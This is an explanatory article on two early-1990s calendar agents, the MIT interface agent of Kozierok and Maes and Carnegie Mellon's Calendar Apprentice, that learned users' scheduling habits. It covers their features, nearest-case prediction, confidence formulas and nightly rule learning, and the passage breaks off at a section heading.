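# Agents that learned to schedule meetings by watching their users: the MIT calendar agent and Carnegie Mellon's Calendar Apprentice

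## Two calendar agents that learned by watching

In the early 1990s, two American research groups wrote calendar programs that learned a person's scheduling habits from that person's decisions. Pattie Maes and her graduate student Robyn Kozierok built one at the Media Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University built the other, the Calendar Apprentice, or CAP. Both programs recorded what the user did with the calendar, searched the record for regularities, and based suggestions on them.

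At MIT such a program was called an *interface agent*, meaning software that takes some initiative in helping a person use an application. In 1990 and 1991, Apple, Hewlett Packard, Digital and a Japanese project called FRIEND21 all produced videos of the computer of the future, with a human-like assistant on the screen. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, wrote that the artificial intelligence of the day fell well short of those videos, and they singled out the lack of a good way for the assistant to acquire its knowledge of the user.

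### What a scheduling assistant has to know

A program needs only six people's calendars to find an hour when all of them are free. It is harder to decide how to answer an invitation for a time that is awkward or already taken. In the MIT system, the user could accept, decline, ask for a different time, or agree to attend part of the meeting. The right choice depends on things that calendars don't show, including how important the person calling the meeting is to the user, whether the topic concerns the user, and which hours the user tries to keep free. Kozierok and Maes mention a meeting with the president of the company, for which a user might well cancel something else. The user would answer a routine request for the same time differently. Even a meeting that doesn't conflict with anything needs a length, a place and a day, and people have habits about all of these. A secretary who has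 worked for someone for a year can fill in most of these details without asking.

In *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), Maes and Kozierok sorted the existing methods for giving a program the secretary's knowledge into two kinds.

Under the first method, the user writes the rules. Maes and Kozierok gave the example of Oval, a system by Malone and Lai in which a user could create a mail-sorting agent by writing rules that automatically moved incoming messages into folders. They objected that this asks too much of the user, who has to see that an agent could help, take the trouble to create one, express the knowledge in an abstract language, and update the rules as working habits change. The objection has some force for calendars too. Many people who always give students half an hour have never put the habit into words, let alone code, and few would remember to revise the rule when the habit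 lapsed.

Under the second method, an engineer supplies the knowledge in advance, as a *domain model* (facts about the application and its subject) and a *user model* (facts about the person). Most researchers on intelligent interfaces used this method. Chin's UCEgo, which helped people use the Unix operating system, held a large body of knowledge about Unix and planned its own actions, such as volunteering a fact or correcting a misconception. Maes and Kozierok objected that the engineer has to enter an enormous amount of knowledge, little of which carries over to the next application. They also objected that the knowledge is fixed, so the agent cannot adjust to a particular user or to changes in that user's habits. And they doubted that any engineer could supply enough knowledge, since people do not always behave rationally and organisations change.

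### Learning from the user instead

Mitchell had met the same obstacle in another field. Researchers working on expert systems, programs that give advice from a large store of rules, had found that getting the rules out of human experts and into the machine was the slowest part of the work, and they called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *LEAP* (Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg, 1985) proposed a way around it called the *learning apprentice*, an interactive assistant that acquires its knowledge by observing the user's actions during routine use. The expert does the job with the program's help, and the program can learn from each step the expert contributes. LEAP itself was an apprentice for designing VLSI circuits, the very densely packed chips of the period.

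Mitchell and his co-authors presented LEAP at the 1985 international conference on artificial intelligence. *A Summary of Machine Learning Papers From IJCAI-85*, by Dietterich, Flann and Wilkins, reviewed the conference's 31 machine-learning papers and listed learning apprentices among the areas receiving the most attention.

Much of what a circuit designer teaches an apprentice like LEAP would presumably serve other designers too, so a company could in principle pay an engineer to write it down once. A calendar agent has to learn a professor's personal habits, such as seeing students on Thursday afternoons, which are of no use to anybody else. Mitchell's case for CAP was that personalised assistants were impractical because building and maintaining a separate body of knowledge for each person cost too much, and an apprentice might lower the cost enough to make them practical.

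Maes and Kozierok arrived at a similar plan from the study of how people use computers. Their hypothesis was that an agent that starts with very little background knowledge can "program itself" by taking its behaviour from the user, provided that two conditions hold:

1. Using the application involves a lot of repetitive behaviour.
2. The repetitive behaviour differs greatly from one user to another.

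If a user's actions contain no regularities, the agent has nothing to learn. If users all share the same habits, the agent can still learn, but Maes and Kozierok conceded that the engineer's method might then give better results. One person could describe the common habit once, and every user would benefit from the first day.

The first condition determines whether an agent can learn at all, and the second whether learning is worth the time it takes. Scheduling seems to meet both, since weekly meetings recur and colleagues arrange their days differently. But Maes and Kozierok did not measure either property in real calendars before they built their agent. They relied on common knowledge of office life and on how the agent performed.

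Maes loosened the wording of these conditions in her July 1994 article "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". As reproduced in *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes, the article requires only that the repetition be "substantial", whether in one user's actions or across several users, and that users be "potentially different". Agents in the article could also ask other users' agents for advice, which fits the looser wording because such advice is useful only if some users resemble one another.

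Neither version of the conditions covers how long a habit has to last. A habit that changes every few months may be gone before an agent has seen enough examples to learn it. Maes and Kozierok counted change as a reason to use learning, because an agent that keeps recording can adapt, while fixed knowledge goes out of date. That is a fair argument, but it leaves open whether the agent can adapt quickly enough to be useful, which only long use on real calendars could show.

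Maes and Kozierok also saw learning as a way to keep users in control of the agent. Ben Shneiderman, a user interface researcher, had argued that an agent that was sophisticated and independent from the start would leave people feeling that they had lost control and no longer understood what was going on. Maes and Kozierok agreed, and compared a learning agent to a newly hired assistant, who is not much help at first but becomes familiar with the employer's ways and takes over tasks one by one. The agent would develop at a similar pace, giving the user time to learn how it reached its suggestions and to decide how much to delegate, if anything. The drawback is that the user does nearly all the work in the early period.

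### The two projects, 1991 to 1994

CAP was the first of the two to enter daily use. From June 1991 a secretary at Carnegie Mellon used it to manage a faculty member's meeting calendar. CAP recorded the secretary's actions, so its record reflected the professor's preferences as the secretary understood and applied them.

Mitchell (1991), in *Personal learning apprentices*, described CAP as a prototype with a fraction of its planned abilities, already collecting data from its one secretary. The group had so far tried its learning methods on two attributes of a meeting. It planned to give copies to other people in the department to test whether the program could adapt to different individuals, which it could not do with a single calendar. The next year, Dent, Boticario and colleagues (1992), in *A Personal Learning Apprentice*, gave a fuller account and presented CAP as the first learning apprentice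 to leave the laboratory for routine use. The claim is plausible, though CAP's lead was only three months. From September 1991 to April 1992, Hermens and Schlimmer's department at Washington State University used their apprentice, which helped fill in repetitive forms.

The MIT papers came out a little later. The first, led by Kozierok, appeared in the proceedings of a 1993 workshop on intelligent user interfaces, and the second, led by Maes, at the American national conference on artificial intelligence the same year. Kozierok (1993) described the work at greater length in *A learning approach to knowledge acquisition for intelligent interface agents*, a master's thesis under Maes. The calendar program was one of two agents that shared a design; the other sorted email. At this stage the MIT scheduler had been tested only with simulated users, whose invitations and replies Kozierok and Maes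 had made up, largely based on people they knew. Tests with colleagues in their own offices were just beginning when the second paper went to press. This matters when comparing the projects, because CAP's evidence comes from very few people over a long time, while MIT's published evidence comes from several invented people over a simulated few months.

The July 1994 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the main American society for computing, carried both Maes's article on agents and *Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant*, in which Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues (1994) described CAP's long run.

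The MIT researchers cited Dent and colleagues' paper on the Carnegie Mellon agent, CAP, while it was still under submission, which suggests that they had seen the manuscript. They called it "a similar project" and noted that its experiments dealt with the details of a meeting, such as its location, length and day of the week, while their own agent predicted how the user would respond to an invitation. They judged the Carnegie Mellon results very promising and drew three contrasts. First, CAP condensed past decisions into general rules before making a suggestion, while the MIT agent went back to the individual cases. They argued that this preserved detail and made its predictions "potentially" better, but neither MIT paper reports a trial of the two methods on the same calendar. Second, the MIT method needed more computing time for each suggestion. Third, the MIT agent attached to every suggestion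 an estimate of how far the user could rely on it.

The record is thinner in the other direction. Mitchell's 1991 reference list includes nothing from MIT, whose scheduling papers had not yet appeared. Its five entries cover LEAP, a forthcoming report on CAP, and earlier work on decision trees and neural networks.

### The basic terms, on one professor's calendar

A made-up example will introduce the vocabulary. A professor keeps her appointments in a calendar program that records every booking. On Monday a doctoral student asks to meet with her alone, and she books thirty minutes.

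To learn how long the professor's meetings last, an agent needs a description of the situation in which she chose the length. Each attribute in the description is a *feature*, such as the visitor's position (student), the number of people attending (one), or perhaps the day of the week. The description and her choice, thirty minutes, make up one *training example*. To learn where she holds meetings, the agent can use the same booking as a second example, with her choice of room in place of the length. The agent has no information about the situation beyond the features, so if she kept the meeting short because the student had little to report that week, it cannot take that into account.

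Over the next twenty meetings she books an hour twelve times and half an hour eight times. *Accuracy* is the share of the agent's predictions that match her choice exactly, so if she sets a meeting at sixty minutes, a suggestion of forty-five is as wrong as a suggestion of fifteen.

To judge an agent's accuracy, one needs a *baseline*, a simpler method to compare it with. The most important one for these projects is the default-value baseline, which always suggests the user's most common recent value. For the professor, that is an hour, which is right for twelve of her twenty meetings, or 60%. Now suppose the agent has learned to suggest half an hour when a student comes alone and an hour otherwise. Nine of the twenty meetings are with a single student, and seven of those last half an hour. Of the other eleven, ten last an hour. The agent is right seventeen times, or 85%, and the 25 points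 above the baseline measure what the features contributed. If the professor had booked an hour for seventeen of the twenty meetings, the baseline alone would have reached 85%, and an agent with the same score would have gained no accuracy from learning.

In January her students begin writing their theses, and she starts giving each of them a full hour. The agent still describes the situation as one student coming alone, but her choice has changed. This is *concept drift*, a change over time in the relation between situations and the user's choices. The autumn examples, in which a student came alone and got half an hour, would now lead the agent to predict the wrong length. A rise in the number of student visits alone would not be concept drift. As long as each visit still lasted half an hour, what the agent had learned would remain correct, and only the baseline would be less accurate.

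Kozierok and Maes anticipated the problem and expected it to be severe at universities, where timetables change often and preferences for particular hours change with them. They expected a person's more general preferences to be steadier. Their agent kept only a limited number of past cases, because very old ones might reflect habits the user had since dropped. They also planned to let users warn the agent when some part of their recent behaviour was about to become a poor guide.

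## Recording the user's decisions as training examples

The builder of a learning agent has to choose early what the agent will predict, because a user's decision becomes a training example only if the program records both the decision and its circumstances. The MIT agent predicted replies to invitations, while CAP predicted the day, start time, length and place of a meeting the user was entering.

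### Replies to invitations at MIT

Everyone in an organisation was to have a personal copy of the MIT program, and the copies sent each other meetings as e-mails in a partly fixed layout that software could read. An invitation waited in a special mailbox until the user, or the agent acting for the user, dealt with it. Users also made other decisions in the program, such as how to respond when a colleague asked to move a meeting. The person who had called the meeting could refuse, pick a new time, or let the agents negotiate one. The working version predicted only the replies to invitations.

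The agent stored every reply as a training example, which Kozierok and Maes called a *situation-action pair*. It described the situation using 32 features, which covered the meeting itself, any meetings it clashed with, and the rest of the user's day and week. For example, a doctoral student might invite the professor to a meeting on Thursday at three, when the professor already has a seminar. The features would cover the invitation, the one clash and the seminar that causes it, and how much of the professor's week meetings already take up. If the professor asks the student for another time, that request is the action.

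A calendar holds most of this information, but not how important the student is to the professor. For that, the agent kept a table of ratings, one for each colleague and one for each keyword that appeared in meeting descriptions. The ratings started out neutral. The user could edit them, and the agent adjusted them when the user blamed a rating for a wrong prediction. Maes and Kozierok described a feature called "initiator importance", which was the rating of the person who had called the meeting. Two colleagues with the same rating would look alike on this feature, so the agent could apply what it had learned from one to the other.

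Kozierok and Maes chose the 32 features and wrote them into the program, so the agent still needed some of the engineering that learning was supposed to remove. They also divided numerical features, such as the hours of meetings already booked that week, into a few ranges by hand, because their learning method expected each feature to have only a few possible values. Some features made sense only in combination. For example, the features describing a clashing meeting meant nothing unless there was a clash. Kozierok and Maes hoped that a later version would build such combinations automatically. They also considered letting users define their own features, either in the programming language Lisp or in some simpler way for people who did not program.

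### The details of a new meeting in CAP

CAP's records looked quite different. Avrim Blum, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, later tried other learning methods on CAP's data, and his paper *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* (1997) prints one record in full. It comes from Mitchell's calendar and is an example from which an agent would learn where he holds meetings. The record has twelve features and an answer, the room dh4301c. Some field names show where the contents came from. Fields that begin with "req" appear to hold what the person making the booking supplied, and CAP labelled three others as inferred but without a value. The fields are sorted on that basis below.

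| Where the information came from | Contents of the record |
|---|---|
| The person making the booking | Type of event: meeting. Seminar name: blank. Course name: blank. Room: dh4301c |
| Worked out from the booking | Number of people: one. Single person: yes. At lunchtime: no |
| Looked up or inferred from facts about the people | Department: computer science. Position: faculty. Member of the user's group: no. Sponsor, speaker's department and group name: no value found |

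The user typed very little of each training example. They would have named the visitor, and CAP used the name to record the visitor's department, their position and whether they belonged to the research group. These attributes let the agent generalise from past meetings with computer science professors to one who had never visited before.

CAP recorded attendees' names, but the twelve features it used to predict a meeting's location leave them out. The features therefore don't distinguish between two computer science professors from outside the group, even if Mitchell always walks over to one and meets the other in his own office. They describe only the meeting and its attendees, not the rest of the day. The MIT agent also recorded clashes and the load of the whole week, because the user's reply to a meeting request depends on them.

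*Classification Problems*, an undated set of lecture slides, gives another version of the location task, apparently drawn from the same calendars. Its features include the attendee, the exact start time, the length, the date, and who scheduled the meeting. A program can log who scheduled the meeting without asking anybody. Thus, even with the same target, people working on the same question chose different features.

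Each of CAP's four targets had its own set of features. Blum counted 12 for location, 11 for duration, 15 for start time and 16 for day of the week. Mitchell's group used a selection procedure to narrow a longer list of features for each target, whereas the MIT researchers had picked theirs purely by judgement.

A feature set had to leave out any feature that gave away the answer, however well it predicted. CAP used the day of the week to help predict the start time, which is fair as long as the day is already settled when the agent makes its suggestion. Using the day of the week to predict the day of the week would give a perfect score without helping the user. Likewise, an agent that predicts a meeting's length from its start and end times is only subtracting, and in practice it would not have the end time until the user had already decided the length. When Blum wanted a single larger set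 for all four targets, he removed every feature that gave away one of the answers, along with those his programs could not represent well, such as images and very precise numbers, leaving 34.

### Examples as a by-product

Both programs collected their examples without asking the user to teach them. CAP put its predictions into the form as default values, which the user could keep or replace, and recorded the value in each field when the booking was finished as the correct answer. If CAP suggested sixty minutes and the user left it alone, it recorded sixty. If the user typed thirty instead, it recorded thirty, so wrong suggestions also produced complete examples.

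The MIT agent worked the same way. If the user accepted its suggestion, it stored the reply as if the user had chosen it unprompted, and if the user did something else, it stored that instead. This is convenient, but it treats a suggestion the user merely let stand the same as a deliberate choice. Maes and Kozierok contrasted their approach with earlier programs by Brad Myers and Henry Lieberman that learned graphical tasks from demonstrations. In those, the user had to tell the program when to watch.

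The MIT design did have two ways of learning that took some effort from the user. After a mistake, the agent explained its prediction and asked whether it had given too much or too little weight to something, such as the person who had called the meeting. The user's action alone would have shown that the prediction was wrong, but not which weight to change. The user could also make up an example. Maes and Kozierok illustrated this with their e-mail agent, where the user creates a dummy message with only the sender filled in and drags it into a folder. The example then matches any message from that sender. For a calendar, the equivalent would be an invitation with only the director's name on it, paired with "accept". Maes and Kozierok had not worked out how much an invented example should count against real ones.

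An agent that learns from routine use needs examples before it can help, and it gets them only if somebody uses the program. So the program has to be worth using before it has learned anything. CAP met this requirement because it was a calendar editor that a secretary could use every day, whether or not its suggestions were good.

The MIT researchers wrote their calendar and e-mail programs from scratch because that made it easier to build in the connections through which an agent could watch and act. When Kozierok and Maes wrote their paper, the calendar's graphical interface was only partly finished and field tests had to wait for it, so the examples in the paper were invented. An invitation also needs two people on the system, one to send it and one to reply, whereas a single secretary entering appointments is enough to produce examples for CAP. The MIT calendar did accept outside appointments,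 but the agent could not arrange those for the user. The MIT project's focus on invitations probably explains part of the difference in evidence between the two projects.

### The calendars that Mitchell's group released

Mitchell's group released its records to other researchers. They include 1,685 examples from User A, who is Tom Mitchell, and 554 from User B, a second faculty member. (Blum calls them User 1 and User 2.) User A's examples cover two years, or about sixteen a week. Each example is one calendar event and involves four decisions: where to meet, for how long, at what time and on which day.

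This is a small collection for a learning experiment, and Blum roughly estimated how much chance could affect the results. If a method is right about half the time, chance will typically shift its score by 1.2 percentage points over 1,685 independent predictions and by 2.1 points over 554. The true margin is likely to be wider because calendar entries are not really independent; a weekly seminar, for example, recurs with much the same answers. A gap of two or three points between two methods on User B's calendar is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

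The small number of people is a more serious limit, because Mitchell planned to try CAP on a variety of individuals. Two calendars can show that a method works for more than one person, but not how much people vary or how well the method works for someone whose week is less regular than a professor's.

### How the target affects learning and scoring

The MIT agent chose from a short list of possible replies that its designers knew in advance. Blum pointed out that CAP's possible answers for location were not known at the start, because a user can hold a meeting in a room that has never appeared in the calendar. The possible values of some features, such as seminar names, were also unknown. The lecture slides simplify the problem by treating location as a choice among a few named rooms, which do not include dh4301c, the room in Blum's example. An agent limited to that list would always get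 that meeting's location wrong. An agent that learns its list from the calendar does better, but it will still get the location wrong for the first meeting in any new room.

Replies are also harder because they depend on more of the user's situation. How a user answers an awkward invitation depends on what else is happening that week and how much the other person matters, which is why the MIT agent had 32 features and a table of ratings. The length of a meeting depends mostly on what kind of meeting it is and who is coming, which CAP could describe with eleven features. Day and start time fall somewhere between. They are simple to record, but they also depend on when the other people are free, and CAP's records include the chosen day and time without those constraints.

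The targets also differ in whether a near miss is useful. A nearly right start time could still give the user a starting point, but exact-match scoring gives it no credit. Blum's programs could not learn from near misses either, because they treated every answer as a piece of text, with 3:00 no closer to 3:30 than to any other time.

Kozierok and Maes ranked the possible actions. Cancelling or moving another meeting in order to attend counted as very positive, simply accepting as moderately positive, asking for a different time as moderately negative, and declining as very negative. They used this ranking to decide how far to adjust a rating after a mistake, but not to score predictions. Predictions were scored only as right or wrong, so predicting "accept" counted as the same error whether the user asked for another time or declined.

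The scores also don't reflect how much harm a mistake would do. If CAP fills in the wrong room, the user can correct it before anyone else sees the booking, but if an agent sends the wrong reply by itself, a colleague receives it. The MIT design let users require more confidence before the agent took actions that were harder to reverse. Even so, accuracy figures for replies and rooms can't be compared directly.

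## Predicting from similar past meetings: the MIT agent

To predict its user's reply, the MIT agent searched its stored examples for the past situations most like the new one and suggested what the user had done in those. This is *memory-based learning*, which makes predictions directly from similar stored cases without first deriving rules from them. The agent used a version that Craig Stanfill and David Waltz published in 1986.

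Mitchell, whose own project took a different approach, later wrote a textbook chapter on these methods, *Instance-Based Learning*. In it, he explains that learning consists simply of storing the data. The program does the remaining computation when it needs a prediction, so it can make a separate estimate for each new case instead of one estimate for all cases.

### Measuring how alike two situations are

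When the doctoral student's invitation clashes with the professor's Thursday seminar, the agent compares the situation with every stored one, feature by feature, and adds up the differences:

distance between two situations = sum over all features of (weight of the feature × distance between its two values)

A small total means the situations are alike. The agent computes both the weights and the value distances from its record of the user's actions.

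Many features have no natural scale, so subtraction can't give the distance between two values such as a seminar and a thesis meeting. Wilson and Martinez, who reviewed many distance measures, noted that a lot of them work well for numbers but badly for unordered values. Stanfill and Waltz instead treated two values as close if they tend to go with the same actions. Payne, Edwards and Green (1997), in *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents*, adapted this method for agents that sorted e-mail and news, and showed the calculation. For each value, the program finds the share of times the user took each action when that value was present. The distance between two values is the sum of the squared differences between those shares.

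Here is a made-up example for one feature, the hours of meetings the professor already has that week. The agent has divided the hours into three ranges and counted her replies to awkward invitations in each:

| Meetings already booked that week | Accepted | Asked for another time |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 80% | 20% |
| Some | 70% | 30% |
| Many | 20% | 80% |

The distance between "few" and "some" is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the distance between "few" and "many" is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The agent computes these distances only from the professor's replies, which were much the same in weeks with few meetings and weeks with some. It has no information that "some" lies between the other two. If she had replied the same way in all three kinds of week, every distance would be 0 and the feature would have no effect on the comparison.

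The weight depends on how consistently the user has taken the same action when a feature had a given value. In Payne and colleagues' version, it comes from taking each action's share of those past cases, squaring the shares and adding them up. The sum is 1 if the user always gave the same reply and 0.25 if the user divided the replies evenly among four possibilities. The feature's value in the new situation sets the weight, so a feature can matter a great deal for one invitation and hardly at all for the next. If an invitation comes from somebody the professor never refuses, the sender's importance gets a heavy weight. If she responds differently from week to week to a colleague of middling importance, the same feature gets a light weight and the agent relies more on the rest of the description.

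This calculation is least reliable when the agent is new. A value that has occurred once has been paired with only one action, so it gets the maximum weight of 1 based on a single reply.

### The score: adding up the five nearest cases

The agent then takes the five nearest stored cases and scores each action that appears among them. An action's score is the sum of 1/distance over the cases in which the user took that action. The agent predicts the action with the highest score.

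Say that the professor accepted in three of the five nearest cases, at distances 2, 4 and 5, and declined in the other two, at distances 3 and 6. The scores are:

- accept: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.95
- decline: 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.50

The agent predicts that she will accept. The nearest case, an acceptance at distance 2, has the most weight, but its 0.50 only ties with the two refusals combined. The cases at distances 4 and 5 break the tie.

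*Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, by Michael Fleming and Robin Cohen of the University of Waterloo, works through a harder case for an e-mail agent built on the same design. A user always files messages from David Fleming in a folder called David and messages about the hockey pool in a folder called Hockey. Then David Fleming sends a message about the hockey pool. The agent gives a weight of 0.90 to the sender, 0.88 to the subject, 0.08 to the list of people copied in and 0.01 to the date. The two nearest messages are from David on other subjects, at distances 0.8714 and 0.8892. The next two are from other people about the hockey pool, at 0.9086 and 0.9090. Summing 1/distance gives 2.272 for the David folder and 2.201 for the Hockey folder, so the David folder wins by about 3%.

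### Confidence

A winning score alone doesn't tell the user how far to trust a prediction, so the agent also computed a confidence level. Users set one level above which the agent would offer its suggestion and a higher one above which it would act without asking. The formula is:

confidence = (1 − (d / n) ÷ (d′ / n′)) × (N / 5)

Here d is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n is how many of the five nearest cases have that action. Similarly, d′ is the distance to the nearest case with any other action, and n′ is how many of the five have another action. N is n + n′. Only cases within a maximum distance, which Kozierok and Maes set at 12.0, count towards n and n′.

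The part in brackets is large when the predicted action has a much closer case than the other actions do and accounts for more of the five cases. The factor N/5 lowers the confidence when the agent can't find five cases that are reasonably similar, as often happens early on. If the user has only ever taken one action, d′ has no value, and the agent sets the part in brackets to 1.

In the professor's case, d is 2, n is 3, d′ is 3 and n′ is 2. The part in brackets is 1 − (0.67 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.56. All five cases are within the maximum distance, so N/5 is 1 and the confidence is 0.56.

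That calculation depends on how one reads the definition of n′. Both MIT papers define it as "the minimum of 1 or the number" of nearby cases with a different action. Taken literally, that is the smaller of the two, so n′ could never be more than 1. The professor's two refusals would then count as one, N would be 4, and the confidence would be (1 − 0.67 ÷ 3) × 4/5, or about 0.62.

The phrase makes much more sense as "at least 1". Kozierok and Maes explain N as the total number of nearby cases, which is five here, but capping n′ at 1 would make N four. They also write that the formula reflects the proportion of the nearest cases that support the prediction, but with a cap, one refusal and two refusals would count the same. A lower limit would keep the formula from dividing by zero when none of the nearby cases had a different action.

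Under the "at least 1" reading, the confidence can exceed 1. If all five cases agree, n is 5 and n′ is still 1, so N is 6. Perhaps the program counted the nearby cases directly instead of adding n and n′.

Both papers also appear to contain a slip. They say that the result is negative, and the agent replaces it with 0, when d/n is smaller than d′/n′. It must be when d/n is larger, since d/n is the smaller of the two in the professor's case and the confidence there is positive. The result would be negative with, for example, one acceptance at distance 2, two refusals at distance 5 and two requests for another time at distance 5. "Accept" wins with a score of 0.50 against 0.40 for each of the others, but the part in brackets is 1 − (2 ÷ 1.25), or −0.6, so the confidence becomes 0. That seems right, as the user did something other than accept in four of the five most similar situations.

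An agent's confidence can take a while to build up. *Collaborative Interface Agents*, a later paper from the MIT group, reports on a mail agent with the same kind of learning method, tested on the real e-mail of two graduate students. A student's new agent needed about 40 examples before it could consistently make suggestions, even though the confidence threshold for making one was only 0.1. Each student had about 100 messages in three days, so 40 examples took little more than a day. Someone who gets five meeting invitations a week would need eight weeks to supply as many. When the new agent could also consult the other student's experienced agent, it was more confident in its correct suggestions from the start, though the two students handled some of their mail in the same way.

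### Adjusting the ratings after a mistake

When the user blamed a wrong prediction on the rating of a person or topic, the agent adjusted that rating. The adjustment was a small constant multiplied by a number that depended on how much more positive or negative the user's action was than the predicted one. If the agent expected the professor to decline the student's invitation, but she accepted and named the student as a reason, the student's rating went up. If the agent expected her to accept a meeting, but she declined and blamed the topic, the topic's rating went down.

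Kozierok and Maes did not give the constant or the multipliers, so the numbers in this example are made up. Declining counts as −2, asking for another time as −1, accepting as +1, and moving another meeting to attend as +2. The constant is 3. If the agent predicts "decline" and the user accepts, the difference is 3 and the rating rises by 9 points. If the user had asked for another time instead, the difference would be 1 and the rating would rise by 3.

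Correcting one colleague's importance rating could affect many later predictions. The agent used the rating as a feature of meetings that colleague called, so after a change it would compare their next invitation with a different set of past cases. Kozierok and Maes wrote that the ratings help to interpret the raw information in memory, which suggests that a new rating also changed how the agent interpreted that colleague's old invitations.

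The MIT researchers called this part of the system reinforcement learning. The term now usually refers to a program that tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. The MIT agent did something simpler. It adjusted a rating slightly in the direction the user indicated, so the correction was only as good as the user's explanation. If a user declined a meeting because she was tired, but blamed the topic because it was on the list of choices, the agent would have lowered a correct rating.

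### Choosing a time for several people

The agents also used predictions and ratings together to suggest a time for a group meeting. The organiser gave a range of dates, and the organiser's agent queried the other agents for their users' free times. It then listed every slot starting on a quarter-hour when everybody was free. If there were none, it listed the slots when everyone whose attendance the organiser considered mandatory was free.

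Each agent then rated the slots for its own user. It predicted how the user would reply to an invitation for that time, and turned the predicted action and the strength of the prediction into a rating. A confident "accept" rated high, and a confident "decline" rated low. The agent put its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 and sent them to the organiser's agent, along with its user's ratings of the other participants, which ran from −100 to +100. The organiser's agent chose the time with the highest convenience:

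convenience of a time = sum over all participants of (the participant's preference for that time × the total importance the others give that participant)

Suppose the professor, her director and a student have several candidate times, including Tuesday at ten and Thursday at three. The professor gives the director an importance of 80 and the student 20. The director gives the professor 50 and the student 10. The student gives the professor 70 and the director 30.

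| Participant | Total importance | Preference for Tuesday | Preference for Thursday | Contribution to Tuesday | Contribution to Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 120 | 50 | 60 | 6,000 | 7,200 |
| Director | 110 | 90 | 40 | 9,900 | 4,400 |
| Student | 30 | 20 | 100 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Total | | 160 | 200 | 16,500 | 14,600 |

Thursday has the higher total preference, 200 to 160, but the formula selects Tuesday because Thursday's advantage comes mostly from the student, whom the others rate as less important.

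The formula can reverse a participant's preferences, a problem Kozierok and Maes did not discuss. Importance ratings can be negative, so a participant's total can be too. If the professor rated the student at −40 instead of 20, his total would be −30, and his strong preference for Thursday would lower Thursday's convenience by 3,000. The agents would then favour times that suited him badly. Replacing negative totals with zero would fix this. A similar problem occurs at the beginning, when all the ratings are neutral. If neutral means 0, as the scale suggests, every time has a convenience of 0, so the formula can't be used to rank them.

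The scheme also required each agent to send its user's opinion of every colleague to another person's agent. Most people would probably rather keep those opinions private.

### Keeping the cases or turning them into rules

Maes and Kozierok gave several reasons for keeping individual cases instead of condensing them into rules.

One was that cases make good explanations. The agent could show the professor the earlier invitations behind its suggestion and point out how they resembled the new one. She would recognise her own meetings and would not have to learn a more abstract language. Fleming and Cohen thought the agent should also state the pattern in a sentence, for example that the user had filed 95% of the messages from this sender in a certain folder. They also argued, more convincingly I think, that users trust an agent more and control it better when they can inspect its rules at any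 time.

The list of similar cases exists only after an invitation arrives, so a professor can't check it for mistakes beforehand, as they could with a rule.

Another reason Maes and Kozierok gave for storing cases was that rules lose detail, a point they had also made when comparing their agent with CAP. They added that programs that revise their rules one example at a time can end up with different rules depending on the order of the examples, and that storing cases avoids this problem.

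Payne and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same 408 e-mail messages, sorted into 12 mailboxes. A program that learned rules chose the right mailbox 65% of the time on average, against 57% for one that used stored cases. Both were nearly perfect on two mailing lists with 27 and 90 messages. The program that used stored cases did badly on a smaller list, which Payne and colleagues attributed to its use of the ten nearest messages. When a mailbox holds only a few messages, most of the ten have to come from other mailboxes.

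The result doesn't settle the matter for calendars, because the MIT agent used five cases instead of ten and gave closer ones more influence. This should reduce the problem but would not remove it. If the professor has agreed to attend part of a meeting only twice, at most two of the five nearest cases can support that reply, and they have to be much closer than the other three to outweigh them.

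The main drawback of keeping cases is the computing time. The agent compares each new situation with every case in memory, so doubling the number of cases doubles the work of making a prediction. It quadruples the work of recomputing the weights and value distances, which Maes and Kozierok proposed doing at night or during lunch breaks. They also limited the number of cases the agent kept, and pointed out that nobody needs an instant prediction of how a user will answer an invitation.

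Fleming and Cohen still counted slowness and the handling of ambiguous situations, like the hockey message, among the design's weaknesses. For that message the formula gives a confidence of only about 0.04, so the agent would probably do nothing and leave the user to notice. They proposed that the agent ask the user when two actions have similar scores, unless it has bothered the user too much recently, and turn the answer into a rule. The agent would check its rules first and go through the stored cases only if none applied. The MIT group was also thinking about combining rules with stored cases. Maes and Kozierok mentioned that Kozierok had worked out how a rule could replace a group of stored cases once all or most of the situations the rule covered had occurred.

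The two MIT papers disagree about how soon the agent can use a new case. Kozierok and Maes wrote that, because of the nightly calculation, the agent cannot learn from anything the user does until the next day. Maes and Kozierok wrote that the agent adds new cases to memory right away and can use them in its next prediction, and that it updates only the weights overnight. If one morning the professor turns down two invitations for Friday, then under the second account those refusals can influence the prediction for a third invitation that afternoon.

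The second account fits the method better. The agent can measure the distance to a new case with the previous day's weights, and Kozierok and Maes described it as storing a case after each action. Payne and colleagues' mail agent worked this way too. It could use each stored case as soon as it was created, but a new message did not affect the rules until the program next rebuilt them, for instance overnight.

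## Learning rules overnight: the Calendar Apprentice

CAP condensed its stored decisions into if-then rules at night, so during the day it only had to look up a rule that fitted the meeting. Blum explains that it did this at night because its learning methods were too slow to run between bookings. The MIT agent instead searched its stored decisions directly whenever an invitation arrived.

### The nightly run

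Every night, CAP went through the same steps:

1. It updated the record of each rule it already had. The record counts the meetings the rule has applied to and how many of those it got right. If a rule stood at 55 out of 58 and then correctly predicted one of the day's bookings, its record became 56 out of 59.
2. It took the latest 180 meetings, a number Mitchell's group had settled on by trial. It drew 120 of them to learn from and kept the other 60 for testing.
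3. It grew a decision tree for each of the four fields it predicted: location, duration, start time and day of the week.
4. It turned every path through each tree into a rule.
5. It dropped any conditions that did not help the rule.
6. It merged the new rules into its list, which it sorted by how well each rule had performed.

User A had about sixteen meetings a week, so 180 meetings cover about eleven weeks, and one working day replaces only about three of them. The draw in step 2 probably made more difference than this from night to night. If CAP drew a new random sample of 120 meetings each night, two successive samples would share only about 80. Tuesday's tree could then differ from Monday's even if the professor's habits had not changed. Merging helps because a good rule from Monday's tree can stay on the list when Tuesday's tree misses it.

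### Growing a tree from ten meetings

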